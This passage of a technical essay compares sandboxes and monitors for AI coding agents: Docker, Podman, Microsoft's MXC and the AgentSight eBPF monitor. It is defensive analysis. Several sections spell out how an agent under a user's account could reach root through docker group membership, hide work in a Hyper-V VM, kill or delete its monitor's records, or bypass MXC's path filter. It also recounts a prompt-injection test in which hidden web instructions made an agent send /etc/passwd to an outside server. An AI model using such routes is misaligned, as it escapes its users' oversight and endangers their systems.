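- A new audit mode could record which files a trusted program used and write a policy from the results. It turns the sandbox off during the recording, so it isn't safe for unfamiliar code.

MXC still couldn't filter connections by address on macOS without a proxy, and the virtual machines were still experimental. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* also describes the Windows function behind BaseContainer as experimental and subject to change. Developers who use the stable SDK should be partly protected because Microsoft can update the SDK to match any changes.

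Removing the warning is weaker evidence than a promise to treat every escape as a security flaw. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. That seems right for process isolation, where one exploitable bug in the Windows kernel could let a command escape.

Programmers discussing MXC on the forum Hacker News in October disagreed about its code. One had almost no confidence in it because the documentation read as if a language model had written it. Another counted about 350,000 lines, though a third replied that at least half were comments or tests. Someone claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. The size of the code is a reason for outside review, but none of the commenters identified a flaw.

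### Should the operating system do the privileged work?

Two design principles for the sandbox in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, support Microsoft's approach. The first is that developers should let the operating system protect the things it controls, and the second is that a sandbox should work even for users who can't get administrator rights. Process isolation satisfies both on a fully updated Windows 11.

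Building isolation into Windows also means that users have to trust fewer companies. Alice already relies on Microsoft for the security of everything on her computer. If she installs agents from three other companies and each has its own privileged installer, she has to trust three more companies with administrator rights. Each installer may leave behind accounts, firewall rules or a service, and each company can make a mistake like the one in Cowork's service. Microsoft can make the same mistake, but its customers have to find and install one fix instead of several.

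Developers save work too. *copilot_here*, a NuGet tool that ran Copilot inside a container, stopped getting new features after GitHub's sandbox reached general release. Its maker now recommends GitHub's sandbox to most users, partly because it doesn't require them to install container software. People without administrator rights probably gain the most, since they may have been unable to install that software.

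**Dependence on Microsoft.** An agent's developer can't repair a fault in Windows. In Copilot's sandbox, PowerShell could wrongly report the top of the drive as its current folder, which made some Git commands fail. GitHub told users to install the September 2026 Windows update or to give Git the full path to their project. Employees whose company controlled updates had to ask its administrators for the update, even though the sandbox didn't need administrator rights.

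Microsoft also sells agents that compete with those of its customers. Its own Copilot Actions was the first agent to use agent workspace, and Microsoft planned to let other developers test the platform later. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a signature from a trusted source, so that it can block malicious ones. It could in principle use the same power to disadvantage a competitor, though I know of no evidence that it has. Outsiders can inspect MXC's source code for unfair treatment, but not the source code of the parts of Windows that it calls.

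**Older computers.** Copilot's Windows sandbox doesn't support Windows 10 or Windows 11 24H2. MXC itself can run on 24H2, but a user there may need the method that edits permissions, which requires an administrator. Microsoft's work therefore does little for people with older computers and standard accounts. For now, OpenAI has to maintain both its own Windows sandboxes and its connection to MXC, so MXC has added to OpenAI's work.

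**Shared flaws.** Holmwood found a flaw in session isolation. When MXC shared a folder with an agent's temporary account, Windows also gave the account access to everything beneath that folder. A request to share `C:\` could therefore have given the agent access to most of the disk. MXC's developers considered this a fault in Windows, and as an emergency measure they made MXC ignore requests to share whole drives and the main system folders.

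The filter compared the text of each request with a list of forbidden paths, so a shortened folder name or a link could bypass it. It also existed only in MXC, so a program calling the Windows component directly would not have had its protection. Microsoft could fix this properly because it supplied both MXC and the Windows component, but every product using session isolation depended on Microsoft to do so.

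Many products could share a flaw of this kind, so an attacker who found an escape could try it against all of them. OpenClaw, another AI agent, has an *Mxc plugin* that runs commands from the agent through MXC's process isolation. Codex and Copilot can also use MXC, and NVIDIA has built its OpenShell sandbox for Windows on MXC.

This objection to process isolation is weaker than it first appears, because Codex's older sandboxes also depend on the Windows kernel. Separate designs wouldn't protect users from a serious kernel flaw, but they would help if the flaw were in MXC's own code, which is newer and changes quickly. Someone running unfamiliar code next to confidential files has good reason to want a virtual machine as well, which still requires an administrator to turn on virtualisation.

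## Docker and Podman: making the administrator step optional or separate

Docker and Podman both run containers, which package a program with the files it needs and separate it from the rest of the computer. In 2026 their makers changed the Windows installers so that they no longer need administrator rights by default. Some work that used to need those rights has moved to optional features, one-time commands or user groups. A developer who never sees a UAC prompt may therefore still have nearly as much power as an administrator.

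### Docker's sandbox for agents

Linux containers rely on namespaces, as bubblewrap's sandbox does. They start quickly but share the computer's kernel. Coding agents often need to build and run containers themselves. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that running Docker inside a container requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation. Developers can instead connect the container to the computer's own Docker service, but then the agent controls that service.

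Docker Sandboxes, a free tool run with the `sbx` command, puts each agent in a micro-VM with its own Linux kernel and Docker Engine. The agent can use `sudo` inside the VM because Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it.

Suppose Alice starts Claude Code with `sbx` in her project folder and asks it to run her Python tests. `results.txt` appears on her disk as soon as a test writes it. When the test tries to contact the server abroad, the connection goes through a proxy on Alice's computer, even if the test ignores proxy settings. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the proxy allows only connections that match a rule. Docker controls the virtual machine's network, so it doesn't need a firewall rule or a separate Windows account for this.

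*Why MicroVMs* promises "no path back to the host", but Docker's documentation describes several:

- The agent can change everything in the project folder, including Git's automatic scripts, which run outside the sandbox and which Codex and Claude Code protect.
- If a file in the project is a hard link, meaning a second name for a file stored elsewhere, the agent can change that file too.
- Local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine, as they do in Cowork.
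- By default, sandboxed programs can ask Alice's SSH agent, which holds her login keys, to sign in to servers for her. They can't copy the keys.

Alice can close the first two paths with the `--clone` option, which gives the agent a private copy of the project and lets her choose which changes to bring back. The agent can still read the original folder, including any password files that Git ignores.

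Docker built its virtual machine software on the hypervisor included in each operating system. Docker lists these requirements for running a sandbox locally:

| System | Minimum | Installing `sbx` | Further setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Version 14, Apple silicon | Homebrew | None listed |
| Windows | Windows 11, Intel or AMD processor | WinGet, without administrator rights | An administrator turns on Windows Hypervisor Platform |
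| Linux | Ubuntu 24.04 | A package, installed with `sudo` | Someone with `sudo` adds the user to the `kvm` group |

On Windows, a developer with a standard account can install Docker's software "with a single command", as Docker advertises, but can't start a local sandbox until an administrator runs another command. On a company's virtual desktop, the people who manage it must also allow one virtual machine to run inside another. Docker's cloud sandboxes avoid both requirements, but the agent then works on a remote computer.

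### Two ways to install Docker Desktop

Docker Desktop, a separate product, runs developers' containers on their own computers. On Windows, people can install it for themselves or for everyone who uses the computer. Docker's *Understand permission requirements for Windows* describes the differences:

| | Per-user | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator needed to install or update | No | Yes |
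| Privileged helper | Not installed | Installed |
| Linux containers through WSL2 | Yes | Yes |
| Linux containers through Hyper-V | No | Yes |
| Windows containers | No | Yes |

Both installations can also use Docker VMM, which doesn't need the privileged helper. Docker VMM is the virtual machine software behind Docker Sandboxes, and Docker released it as a beta for Docker Desktop on Windows in August 2026.

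In July, Docker made per-user installation the installer's default (Docker, 2026). In September, Docker Desktop began offering to convert existing all-users installations during updates. Docker expects WSL2 to be enough for the vast majority of users, so most should lose little by switching.

The per-user installer can't turn on virtualisation, though. An administrator has to enable WSL2 once on each computer, and Docker VMM needs Windows Hypervisor Platform. Until version 4.95, released in October, a per-user installation could finish without an error on a computer where Virtual Machine Platform was off. Docker Desktop then wouldn't start, and Chloe would have found out only after installing it that she still needed an administrator.

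Companies may end up with the helper even if their developers don't need it, because the MSI package Docker designed for central deployment supports only all-users installation. The package also can't be installed on a computer where anyone already has a per-user copy.

**What the helper does.** The helper, `com.docker.service`, runs as SYSTEM, like earlier versions of Cowork's service. It has a fixed set of jobs:

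- create, start, stop and delete Docker's Hyper-V virtual machine, and move its disk file;
- start and stop the engine for Windows containers, and delete those containers' data;
- add Docker's entries to the hosts file, where Windows looks up the addresses of named computers;
- check whether the Windows features that Docker needs are on.

Docker's developers wrote the virtual machine's name into the helper's code, so callers can't use the helper to control other virtual machines. This limits the harm the helper could do as a confused deputy. But it still handles files as SYSTEM, which is where Cowork's service went wrong.

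Docker lets only members of a Windows group called `docker-users` send commands to the helper, through a named pipe (a channel between programs). The installer adds the person who ran it to the group, and an administrator has to add anyone else. Docker warns that membership is "equivalent to granting administrative privileges on the host".

Windows containers are one way to get those privileges. They run directly on Windows, without a virtual machine. If someone enables them during installation, every member of `docker-users` can use a container's administrator account, which is also an administrator of the whole computer. IT departments can prevent this with the `--no-windows-containers` option. People who only run Linux containers through WSL2 don't need to be in the group, so IT departments can also leave them out.

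For companies that install Docker Desktop for all users, a white paper from Docker recommends starting the helper whenever Windows boots and adding each developer to `docker-users`. Chloe can then use Hyper-V containers without seeing a UAC prompt, because an administrator has already approved the helper's work indefinitely. That approval probably also covers an agent running directly under her account. If the company has also enabled Windows containers, the agent may be able to become an administrator without further approval.

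Docker has gone further on the Mac by removing a root helper that an agent could have misused. Docker lists the helper only for version 4.88 and earlier. One of the helper's jobs was to open network ports below 1024, which Docker Desktop has done directly since version 4.97.

### Podman's one-time preparation

Podman is an open-source alternative to Docker. On Windows, it runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, called a Podman machine, using either WSL2 or Hyper-V. The old installer needed administrator rights and could turn on either system. Podman 6 made per-user installation the default and moved virtualisation setup to `podman machine init`, the command that creates the machine (Podman, 2026). If virtualisation is not already set up, the user still needs an administrator to run that command.

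Podman 5 couldn't create a Hyper-V machine from a terminal without administrator rights, even if Hyper-V was already on. Podman's *Hyper-V Machines for Unprivileged Users* gives two reasons. Windows and the virtual machine communicate through Hyper-V sockets, which need registry entries that only administrators can add. A typical machine uses four sockets: one for the network, one for events and two for shared folders. Windows also lets only administrators and members of the Hyper-V Administrators group start or stop these virtual machines.

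Podman 6 can handle both requirements with one command, which an administrator runs in advance:

`podman system hyperv-prep`

The command creates the registry entries, which remain after a machine is removed so that later machines can reuse them. It then adds the current user to the Hyper-V Administrators group. After that, Chloe can create and run Podman machines from an ordinary terminal. She can view the changes without elevation by using `--status`, and an administrator can undo them with `--reset`. OpenAI's Windows guide gives no removal steps for Codex's sandbox, so Podman is better in this respect.

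Adding the "current user" to the group could cause trouble in a company, because Podman's manual lists no option for naming someone else. An IT worker who runs the command from their own account would probably add that account, and would then have to add Chloe separately.

If nobody has prepared the computer, Podman shows a UAC prompt and, if it is approved, reruns the user's command with administrator rights. Alice can approve the prompt, but Chloe can't. A per-user installation keeps Podman in Alice's own folder, where an unsandboxed agent running as Alice could replace it with another program. If she then approved the prompt, she would run the agent's program as administrator. The prompt shows the program's publisher, so she might notice. A machine-wide installation would largely avoid this risk, and preparing the computer beforehand would leave her fewer prompts to check.

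### What membership of Hyper-V Administrators allows

The group membership remains after Podman's preparation ends, until someone removes it. According to Microsoft, members have "complete and unrestricted access to all the features in Hyper-V". Microsoft created the group so that organisations could have fewer full administrators, and it makes sense for that purpose. Membership doesn't let Chloe install a driver or change the Windows firewall, for example, but it does let her control every Hyper-V virtual machine on the computer, including those unrelated to Podman.

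An agent running directly under Chloe's account also gets this permission. It could create a virtual machine and work inside it, where security software running on Windows would have difficulty monitoring its actions. It could do this without exploiting a flaw in Podman or Windows, and without waiting for her to approve a prompt.

Some organisations treat this membership itself as a security risk. The US Defense Department's security rules for Windows 11, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Only authorized user accounts must be allowed to create or run virtual machines* (2026), require administrators to remove unauthorised members of the group. Security staff must also keep a record of each person who may run virtual machines. The rules aim to stop users from running another operating system to get around the computer's security. A department following these rules would have to authorise Chloe before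 running Podman's preparation command.

Docker's helper service controls only one Hyper-V virtual machine, but a mistake in its code could expose the whole computer. Podman leaves no such service behind, but its group membership gives Chloe, and any agent running as her, broader control over virtual machines. Podman's approach seems safer if she runs her agent inside a virtual machine and doesn't let it use her Windows account. If the agent runs directly on Windows, the membership gives it a power it probably doesn't need.

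### Group membership on Linux

On Linux, these two commands look almost the same:

`sudo usermod -aG kvm $USER`

`sudo usermod -aG docker $USER`

The first lets Alice use the processor's virtualisation features, which Docker Sandboxes needs. The second lets her control the Docker daemon, the background service that manages containers and normally runs as root. Docker warns that the `docker` group "grants root-level privileges".

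Members don't need to find a bug to use those privileges. An agent running as Alice could proceed as follows:

1. It asks the daemon to start a container and share the computer's entire disk with it, which Docker confirms the daemon allows.
2. It runs a command as root inside the container.
3. The command changes a system file on the real disk, such as the one that lists who may use `sudo`.

Alice never has to enter a password, so someone who installed Docker to contain an agent could have made an agent outside the container more powerful. Claude Code users who exempt Docker commands from the sandbox face the same problem. If Alice belongs to the `docker` group, an exempted command can reach the daemon, which runs as root.

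Docker also describes a way to require a password for this access. Alice stays out of the group and, when she needs Docker, enters a group password to open a terminal that can use it. Programs outside that terminal can't use the daemon. But malicious code running as Alice could alter her terminal's startup files and wait for her to enter the password. The password also doesn't limit what a program can do once it reaches the daemon.

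People who only want Docker's agent sandbox on Ubuntu can install `sbx` without Docker Engine. They still need `sudo` during setup, but they don't have to keep a Docker service running as root afterward.

### Containers without root

Docker's rootless mode reduces the daemon's power by running both the daemon and its containers inside a user namespace. Root in a container then corresponds to Alice's account outside it. If an agent asks the daemon to share the whole disk with a container, the container's root user can change only files that Alice could already change, so it can't edit the list of `sudo` users.

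According to *Rootless mode*, a copy of Docker's guide, even installation needs no root privileges if the computer meets the prerequisites. An administrator may have to set those up first. Containers often use several user accounts, so Linux needs a range of spare user IDs to assign to them. Collabnix, a site about container software, recommends at least 65,536 for each user, listed in two system files. Two small programs with extra privileges assign the IDs, and they must already be installed. Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces can add another step.

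Podman also supports rootless containers, and some makers of agent software use them. NVIDIA, for example, supports rootless Podman for one of its agent products on certain Linux and WSL2 systems, though Docker is the default there.

Rootless mode alone doesn't protect Alice's own files from the agent. She also has to run the agent inside the container and share only the files it needs, not her whole home folder. The agent would still share her computer's kernel, so a micro-VM would give her stronger protection, but on Ubuntu someone with `sudo` would have to add her to the `kvm` group first.

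## Monitoring agents with root access

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't show Alice what the agent did within those limits. Codex and Claude Code keep their own logs, which are usually enough to find out why a task failed. A separate monitor can produce more trustworthy evidence, but to see every process on the computer it normally needs root, or equivalent rights on Windows. It also keeps those rights for as long as it is monitoring, whereas Codex's setup program has administrator rights only during setup.

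### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

An agent's log contains only what its developers programmed it to record. When Alice asks Codex to run her tests, the log shows the command and whatever the tests printed. If a test starts another program that reads her files, the log may not show it. In *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) compares Codex's own log with a separate one from the Linux kernel. Vaughan considers Codex's log adequate for most development but wants the kernel log as well for regulated companies and for agents that run unattended for hours.

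Malicious code that runs as Alice outside a sandbox can also edit or delete the log. InfoQ's *Kernel-Level Ground Truth* describes a break-in where the attacker first killed the program that collected the logs, which hid everything that followed. Elastic, which makes monitoring software, warns that a program can easily tamper with event records that Windows creates inside that program's own process, and prefers records from the kernel.

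A monitor running under Alice's account has the same weakness, because an unsandboxed agent could stop it. It also couldn't detect which files another user's programs open, so it would miss much of what an agent did under a separate account. Running the monitor as root solves both problems, provided that the agent doesn't have root too.

### How eBPF watches from inside the kernel

On Linux, many monitors use eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel without a driver. A monitor attaches these programs, called probes, to particular events. For example, a probe on the kernel's `connect` function runs whenever a process opens a network connection, and can record the process, the user and the destination.

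Before an eBPF program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier examines every path through it. The verifier rejects the program if it can't establish that the program will finish and stay within the memory it may use. Developers sometimes have to rewrite harmless programs that are too complicated for the verifier to check. An eBPF program is much less likely than an ordinary driver to crash the computer. However, the verifier is itself kernel software and can have bugs, so InfoQ goes too far in concluding that it removes the risk of a crash entirely.

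The verifier doesn't check what a monitor does with the data it collects. A program that copies all of Alice's prompts to a stranger can pass, so Linux restricts who may load these programs. Since version 5.8, a monitor can use the `CAP_BPF` permission instead of the much broader `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, and InfoQ recommends adding only two others, `CAP_PERFMON` and `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE`. A monitor with these permissions can't edit system files as root can, but its probes can still read the kernel's memory, so the narrower permissions protect users' privacy less well than they protect the computer from damage.

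### How AgentSight connects words to actions

An ordinary kernel monitor might record that Python opened a file, but not that it did so in response to a model's output. AgentSight, an open-source monitor for Linux, collects and combines both kinds of evidence (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

Agents normally encrypt their messages to and from the model with TLS, which also protects web pages. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` in the encryption library. It copies a prompt just before encryption and the model's reply just after decryption, so it doesn't need to break the encryption or redirect the traffic. Claude Code includes its own copy of the library, so AgentSight has to find the functions inside Claude Code's program file.

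Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy computer produces too many of these events to store, so AgentSight tracks every process the agent starts, and every process those start in turn. It discards events from all other processes before they leave the kernel.

AgentSight then uses three signals to match the two records:

- **Ancestry:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
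- **Timing:** the action came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Content:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

Suppose the model replies with a command to run Alice's tests. Python starts a moment later as a descendant of the agent, and its command matches the reply, so all three signals agree. Twenty seconds into the tests, the malicious package contacts the server abroad. The server's address wasn't in the model's reply, and the timing window has closed, so only ancestry connects the two events. AgentSight can still show that the connection came from the agent's test run, but ancestry doesn't establish that the model intended the connection, and in this case it didn't.

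A filter based on process ancestry alone can fail too. If Alice belongs to the `docker` group, the agent can ask the Docker daemon to start a container. The container's processes descend from the daemon instead of the agent, so the filter would discard them. AgentSight can watch a container if the user names it, but the user has to know about the container in advance.

An agent with root could remove the probes, although Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they watch "tamper-proof". A program with an unfamiliar encryption library could hide the contents of its messages, but not the connection itself. Linux's io_uring interface also lets a program open files and connections without making the usual calls to the kernel, so a monitor that watches only those calls would miss the files and connections opened this way.

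After matching the records, AgentSight can send them to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst and explain anything suspicious.

### What the tests found

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three problems. In the security test, they asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page, where hidden instructions made it read `/etc/passwd` and send the file to an outside server as though this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated an attack as highly likely because the agent's actions didn't fit the task.

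On a modern Linux system, `/etc/passwd` lists accounts but not passwords, and any user can read it. A monitor that only checked for access to secret files might therefore have missed the attack. This monitor caught it because it had information about the agent's task.

The other two tests concerned wasted work. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments, and the second model detected the loop. In the third test, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six coding agents working together, which showed that some agents repeatedly waited for files that others had locked.

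These tests show that the method can work, but not how often. Zheng and colleagues report only one attack and give no false-alarm rate. They also don't report any attack on the second model, which has to read text that an attacker may have written. That model runs in the background while the agent continues, so its warning could arrive after the file has gone.

To measure the cost, they ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight:

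| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase was 2.9%, so the paper's claim of less than 3% overhead is true on average but not for two of the three tasks. A model's response time can vary by a second or more, and three runs are too few to separate that variation from AgentSight's effect. Still, the slowdown seems small enough that few developers would reject the tool over it.

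### What AgentSight needs and what its operator can see

Live recording with eunomia-bpf's AgentSight needs `sudo` or permissions such as `CAP_BPF` or `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, according to the project's guide. Running it in a Docker container doesn't avoid this, because the container then needs privileged access to the computer.

The record can include prompts, replies, file paths, network destinations and request headers. If Alice pastes a customer's medical history into a prompt, the person running the monitor can read it. They can also read any password or private key in a file that the agent sends to the model. Headers often contain the token that identifies Alice to the model's provider, and anyone who copied it might be able to use her account. If the second model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives the record too.

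AgentSight's filter limits collection to the agent, but anyone with root can change the filter. On a shared server, the same kind of probe could read other people's traffic. A user who approves the monitor therefore has to trust its operator with more data than it currently collects.

By default, AgentSight saves each recording as a database in the current folder, which is often the project the agent is working on. On Linux, the owner of a folder can normally delete a file there even if root created it, so an unsandboxed agent running as Alice could delete the record of its actions. Alice might also upload the database by accident when she shares her project. Choosing another folder with the `--db` option helps only if Alice's account can't change that folder. AgentSight can also export records of model calls to another computer, where an agent on her laptop would have more trouble altering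 them.

### Whether the agent gets root too

A typical command for recording Claude Code is:

`sudo agentsight record -- claude`

This appears to start Claude Code as root, but eunomia-bpf's guide states that only the probes have elevated rights. The source code of an earlier version, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.13* (2026), shows how this works:

1. AgentSight creates the agent's process and looks up which user typed `sudo`.
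2. It switches the process to that user's account and main group.
3. It pauses the process before the agent starts, so that the agent can't act unobserved.
4. It attaches the probes and lets the agent run.

Claude Code therefore runs as Alice. But if she signed in directly as root, there is no `sudo` user to switch to, and in that version the agent keeps root. This could happen on a rented server, where many people always work as root. The agent could then disable the monitor that root access was supposed to protect.

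The switch was also incomplete, because a Linux process can belong to several groups and the code changes only the main one. An agent started through `sudo` would probably remain in root's group. That is far less dangerous than root access, but it lets the agent read files restricted to that group.

Alice can also start this version without `sudo`. AgentSight then asks for her password and runs only the programs that manage the probes as root. The rest runs under her account, where an unsandboxed agent could kill it and probably continue unobserved. Starting AgentSight with `sudo` is safer because the agent can't kill a program that runs as root. AgentSight stops the agent if the probes don't start or if they stop sending events.

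If the password check fails, the same version suggests giving the user passwordless `sudo` for the probe programs. This is risky if Alice's account can change those programs, because an agent could replace one of them with its own code and run it as root. Allowing passwordless `sudo` for everything would be worse, since the agent could then become root at any time.

### Reading saved histories without root

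The AgentSight project also includes an offline profiler, `agentpprof`, which doesn't need `sudo`. It reads the session histories that Codex and Claude Code have saved in Alice's account and shows which projects, prompts and models used the most tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for. On Windows and macOS, AgentSight relies on these saved histories because eBPF recording requires Linux.

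The profiler would be enough to answer most questions about cost. It could also show that an agent had tried the same failing command thirty times, so detecting one of the three problems in Zheng and colleagues' tests probably didn't require root. But it can't recover anything missing from the history. In Alice's case, it would show that the agent ran her tests, but not that a package contacted a server abroad. It would also repeat any false entry that malicious code had added to the history.

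### The CrowdStrike outage

Even a monitor with honest operators can do a lot of damage if it fails. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its Windows version includes a kernel driver, which can stop malicious programs before they run. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed millions of computers.

The update was one of the data files that CrowdStrike regularly sends to Falcon with rules for recognising new attacks. It contained no new program code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company had added a type of rule that February for attacks that misuse named pipes. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the early rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never had to look it up.

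One of the new rules in July required a particular value for input 21. Falcon tried to read it and went past the end of the list, into memory it wasn't supposed to use. Windows can close an ordinary program that does this, but Falcon did it inside the kernel, so Windows itself crashed. CrowdStrike had a validation program to catch bad rules, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

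Microsoft's certification programme had tested the driver with the rule files current at the time, but it couldn't test those that CrowdStrike wrote later. An administrator who installed Falcon was therefore trusting every later rule file as well as the driver.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that these were under 1% of Windows machines but included computers at airports. Hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes computers that kept crashing and restarting. Falcon's driver loads early to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, so an affected computer could crash again before downloading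 the corrected file. IT staff often had to start such machines in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by CrowdStrike's own measure. The company added the missing checks, began releasing new rules to a few computers at a time, and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

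The eBPF verifier would probably have caught the mistake that caused the outage, because it exists partly to reject programs that could read past the end of a list. The outage therefore doesn't show that every root monitor is likely to crash a computer. A monitor can still cause an outage in other ways, particularly if it blocks actions as well as recording them. Tetragon, an eBPF tool, can kill a process that breaks a rule, so a badly written rule could make it kill an important service. InfoQ recommends using such tools only to observe at first, then to send alerts, and to block actions only once the rules have proved reliable.

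Attackers can also exploit privileged security software. In September 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published attacks that used flaws in products from CrowdStrike, Avast and others to gain full control of Windows (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). The flaw in Cowork's service created a similar risk.

### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

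After the outage, Microsoft began working with security companies on a way to protect Windows with less third-party code in the kernel. In November 2024, it announced that its partners would release updates gradually and that it was developing the features they would need to work outside the kernel. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported in June that CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET and others would get a private preview in July.

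The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Windows' own code collects events in the kernel and passes them to a security product that runs outside the kernel. The product can then have Windows block an action. Windows also has a way to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

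The first release covers areas such as files, processes and the registry, where Windows stores its settings. Microsoft doesn't list network connections, which are very important for detecting data theft by an agent.

Security companies have only begun to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos each planned to support it in one product before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike and ESET expect to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft plans a preview for Defender. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI give dates in the first half of 2027.

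A product that supports the platform may still keep its kernel driver. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already provides. In 2024 CrowdStrike had argued that a robust security product would need a driver for at least some of its functions until significant work was done on Windows. By late 2026, Microsoft had built an alternative to kernel drivers, but the largest security companies had not yet moved their main products onto it.

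A monitor outside the kernel can still have administrator rights. If it runs as SYSTEM, it can read every user's files and send them elsewhere. Microsoft's change makes a crash less likely to take down the whole computer, but does much less to protect privacy.

### How macOS approves monitors

Apple has offered a similar arrangement since 2019. Its Endpoint Security framework lets a monitor receive process and file events from the macOS kernel, and block some actions, without adding code to the kernel. Other Apple frameworks do the same for network traffic.

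A company first needs Apple's permission to sell an Endpoint Security monitor, which Apple attaches to the program's signature. The person installing the monitor then approves it in System Settings, where macOS normally asks for an administrator's password. They must also grant it Full Disk Access, a separate permission to read private files. An employer can approve both in advance through MDM, the software organisations use to manage their computers, so Chloe never sees a request she can't approve.

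Users learn more from these separate approvals than from a single UAC prompt, because the approvals show that the program would monitor the system and read private files. Monitoring on macOS no longer requires another company's kernel code, but the part of the program that receives the events still has to run as root.

### Do agents justify a permanent root monitor?

An agent can run hundreds of commands while its user is at lunch, and nobody can say in advance which of them will matter. One could argue that a root monitor should therefore always be running. But Alice can get much of the same evidence from sources with less power over her computer:

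| What Alice wants to know | Narrower source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| What the model asked for | The agent's session history or hooks | Anything the agent doesn't record, and tampering |
| Which sites the commands contacted | The sandbox's network proxy | Usually, the contents of encrypted messages |
| Which project files changed | A comparison with an earlier copy | Files that a command read but didn't change |
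| Which processes ran and what they read | A monitor inside the agent's virtual machine | Anything the agent does outside it |

The network proxy is especially useful in Claude Code's sandbox on macOS and Linux because commands there can't bypass it. If the malicious package in Alice's tests tried to use the proxy, the proxy could record the attempt without a permanent root process.

Records from a proxy are weaker evidence if programs can bypass the proxy or turn it off. Wazuh makes a monitor that works through a proxy. When someone disables the monitor, the user's tools keep working but the monitor records nothing, so an empty record could mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor was off. Wazuh reduces this ambiguity by marking the computer as "disabled".

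A virtual machine lets a monitor run as root without having access to the whole computer. Anthropic's beta feature for running security software inside Cowork's virtual machine works this way. The monitor can see every process that Claude's commands start there, but not Ben's email or the parts of Cowork that run directly on Windows. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can use `sudo` inside the virtual machine, so it could remove a monitor there. Alice would then have to rely on the proxy outside the virtual machine.

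Some monitors need root only during installation. Installing the background service for Elastic's data collector, Elastic Agent, requires root, but the service can then run under a less powerful account. Administrators can also remove the collector's root rights centrally after installation. Restoring them requires running a command on the computer itself or reinstalling the software, so an attacker with access only to the central system couldn't easily do it. Without root, the collector can read only what its account can read, which may be enough if it needs only the AI agent's logs.

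Even companies with kernel access use narrower data sources to monitor agents. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian, which combines hooks inside the agent, network inspection and monitoring of the computer. The hooks can show which task the agent was working on when it ran a command, which the kernel can't.

Root monitoring is hardest to replace when an agent runs directly under Alice's account without a sandbox, because only a privileged monitor could reliably record everything the agent read. But if Alice is willing to give an administrator's approval, it would usually be better to use it to install a sandbox, which could prevent the theft instead of only recording it.

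If she still needs a full record, perhaps to investigate an agent that keeps behaving strangely, she can run AgentSight with `sudo` for one session. The monitor's rights end when the agent exits. AgentSight can also install a background service that starts automatically, but that would leave a privileged program and a growing collection of her prompts on the computer, with little benefit if she only investigates occasionally.

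A company that already runs EDR software takes on less risk by using it to watch agents, because the software has the necessary rights and somebody is already responsible for updating it. The company would still have to decide how much of its employees' prompts to collect. Adding a second root monitor just for agents would be harder to justify, because the company would have to trust another vendor's updates on every computer, and its existing software and the sandbox's proxy could supply most of the same evidence.

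## How people respond to requests for administrator rights

When a user refuses the administrator step, or can't complete it, the protection that remains depends on the product's fallback. There are five common outcomes:

| What happens | Example | What the user can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker sandbox | Codex on Windows | Nearly all the same work | Hostile code can get past the network limits |
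| No sandbox | Claude Code on Linux, by default, if bubblewrap is missing | All the same work | Approved commands run with all of the user's rights |
| Feature withheld | Cowork in the Windows app | Chat, but not local Cowork tasks | The user may turn to a less isolated agent |
| Cloud execution | Docker's cloud sandboxes | Much of the same work, on a remote computer | Files leave the user's computer |
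| Request to IT | Codex or Cowork on a company laptop | Wait, or use another fallback | The IT team may take days or say no |

These outcomes can overlap. OpenAI advises employees whose laptops block the elevated sandbox to ask their IT team for help and use the unelevated sandbox in the meantime. That makes sense for a delay of a day or two. But once Codex is working, an employee has little reason to keep asking the IT team, and can easily end up using the unelevated sandbox permanently.

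Some IT teams want to help but lack the tools. In *Codex Store App* (2026), a poster on the forum of BeyondTrust, which makes software for managing administrator rights, complained that Codex users saw the message "Couldn't set up agent sandbox with admin permissions" and then an ordinary UAC prompt. The poster blamed this on OpenAI distributing the app through the Microsoft Store, and the only reply agreed that control over Store apps was still limited. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how many companies have the problem.

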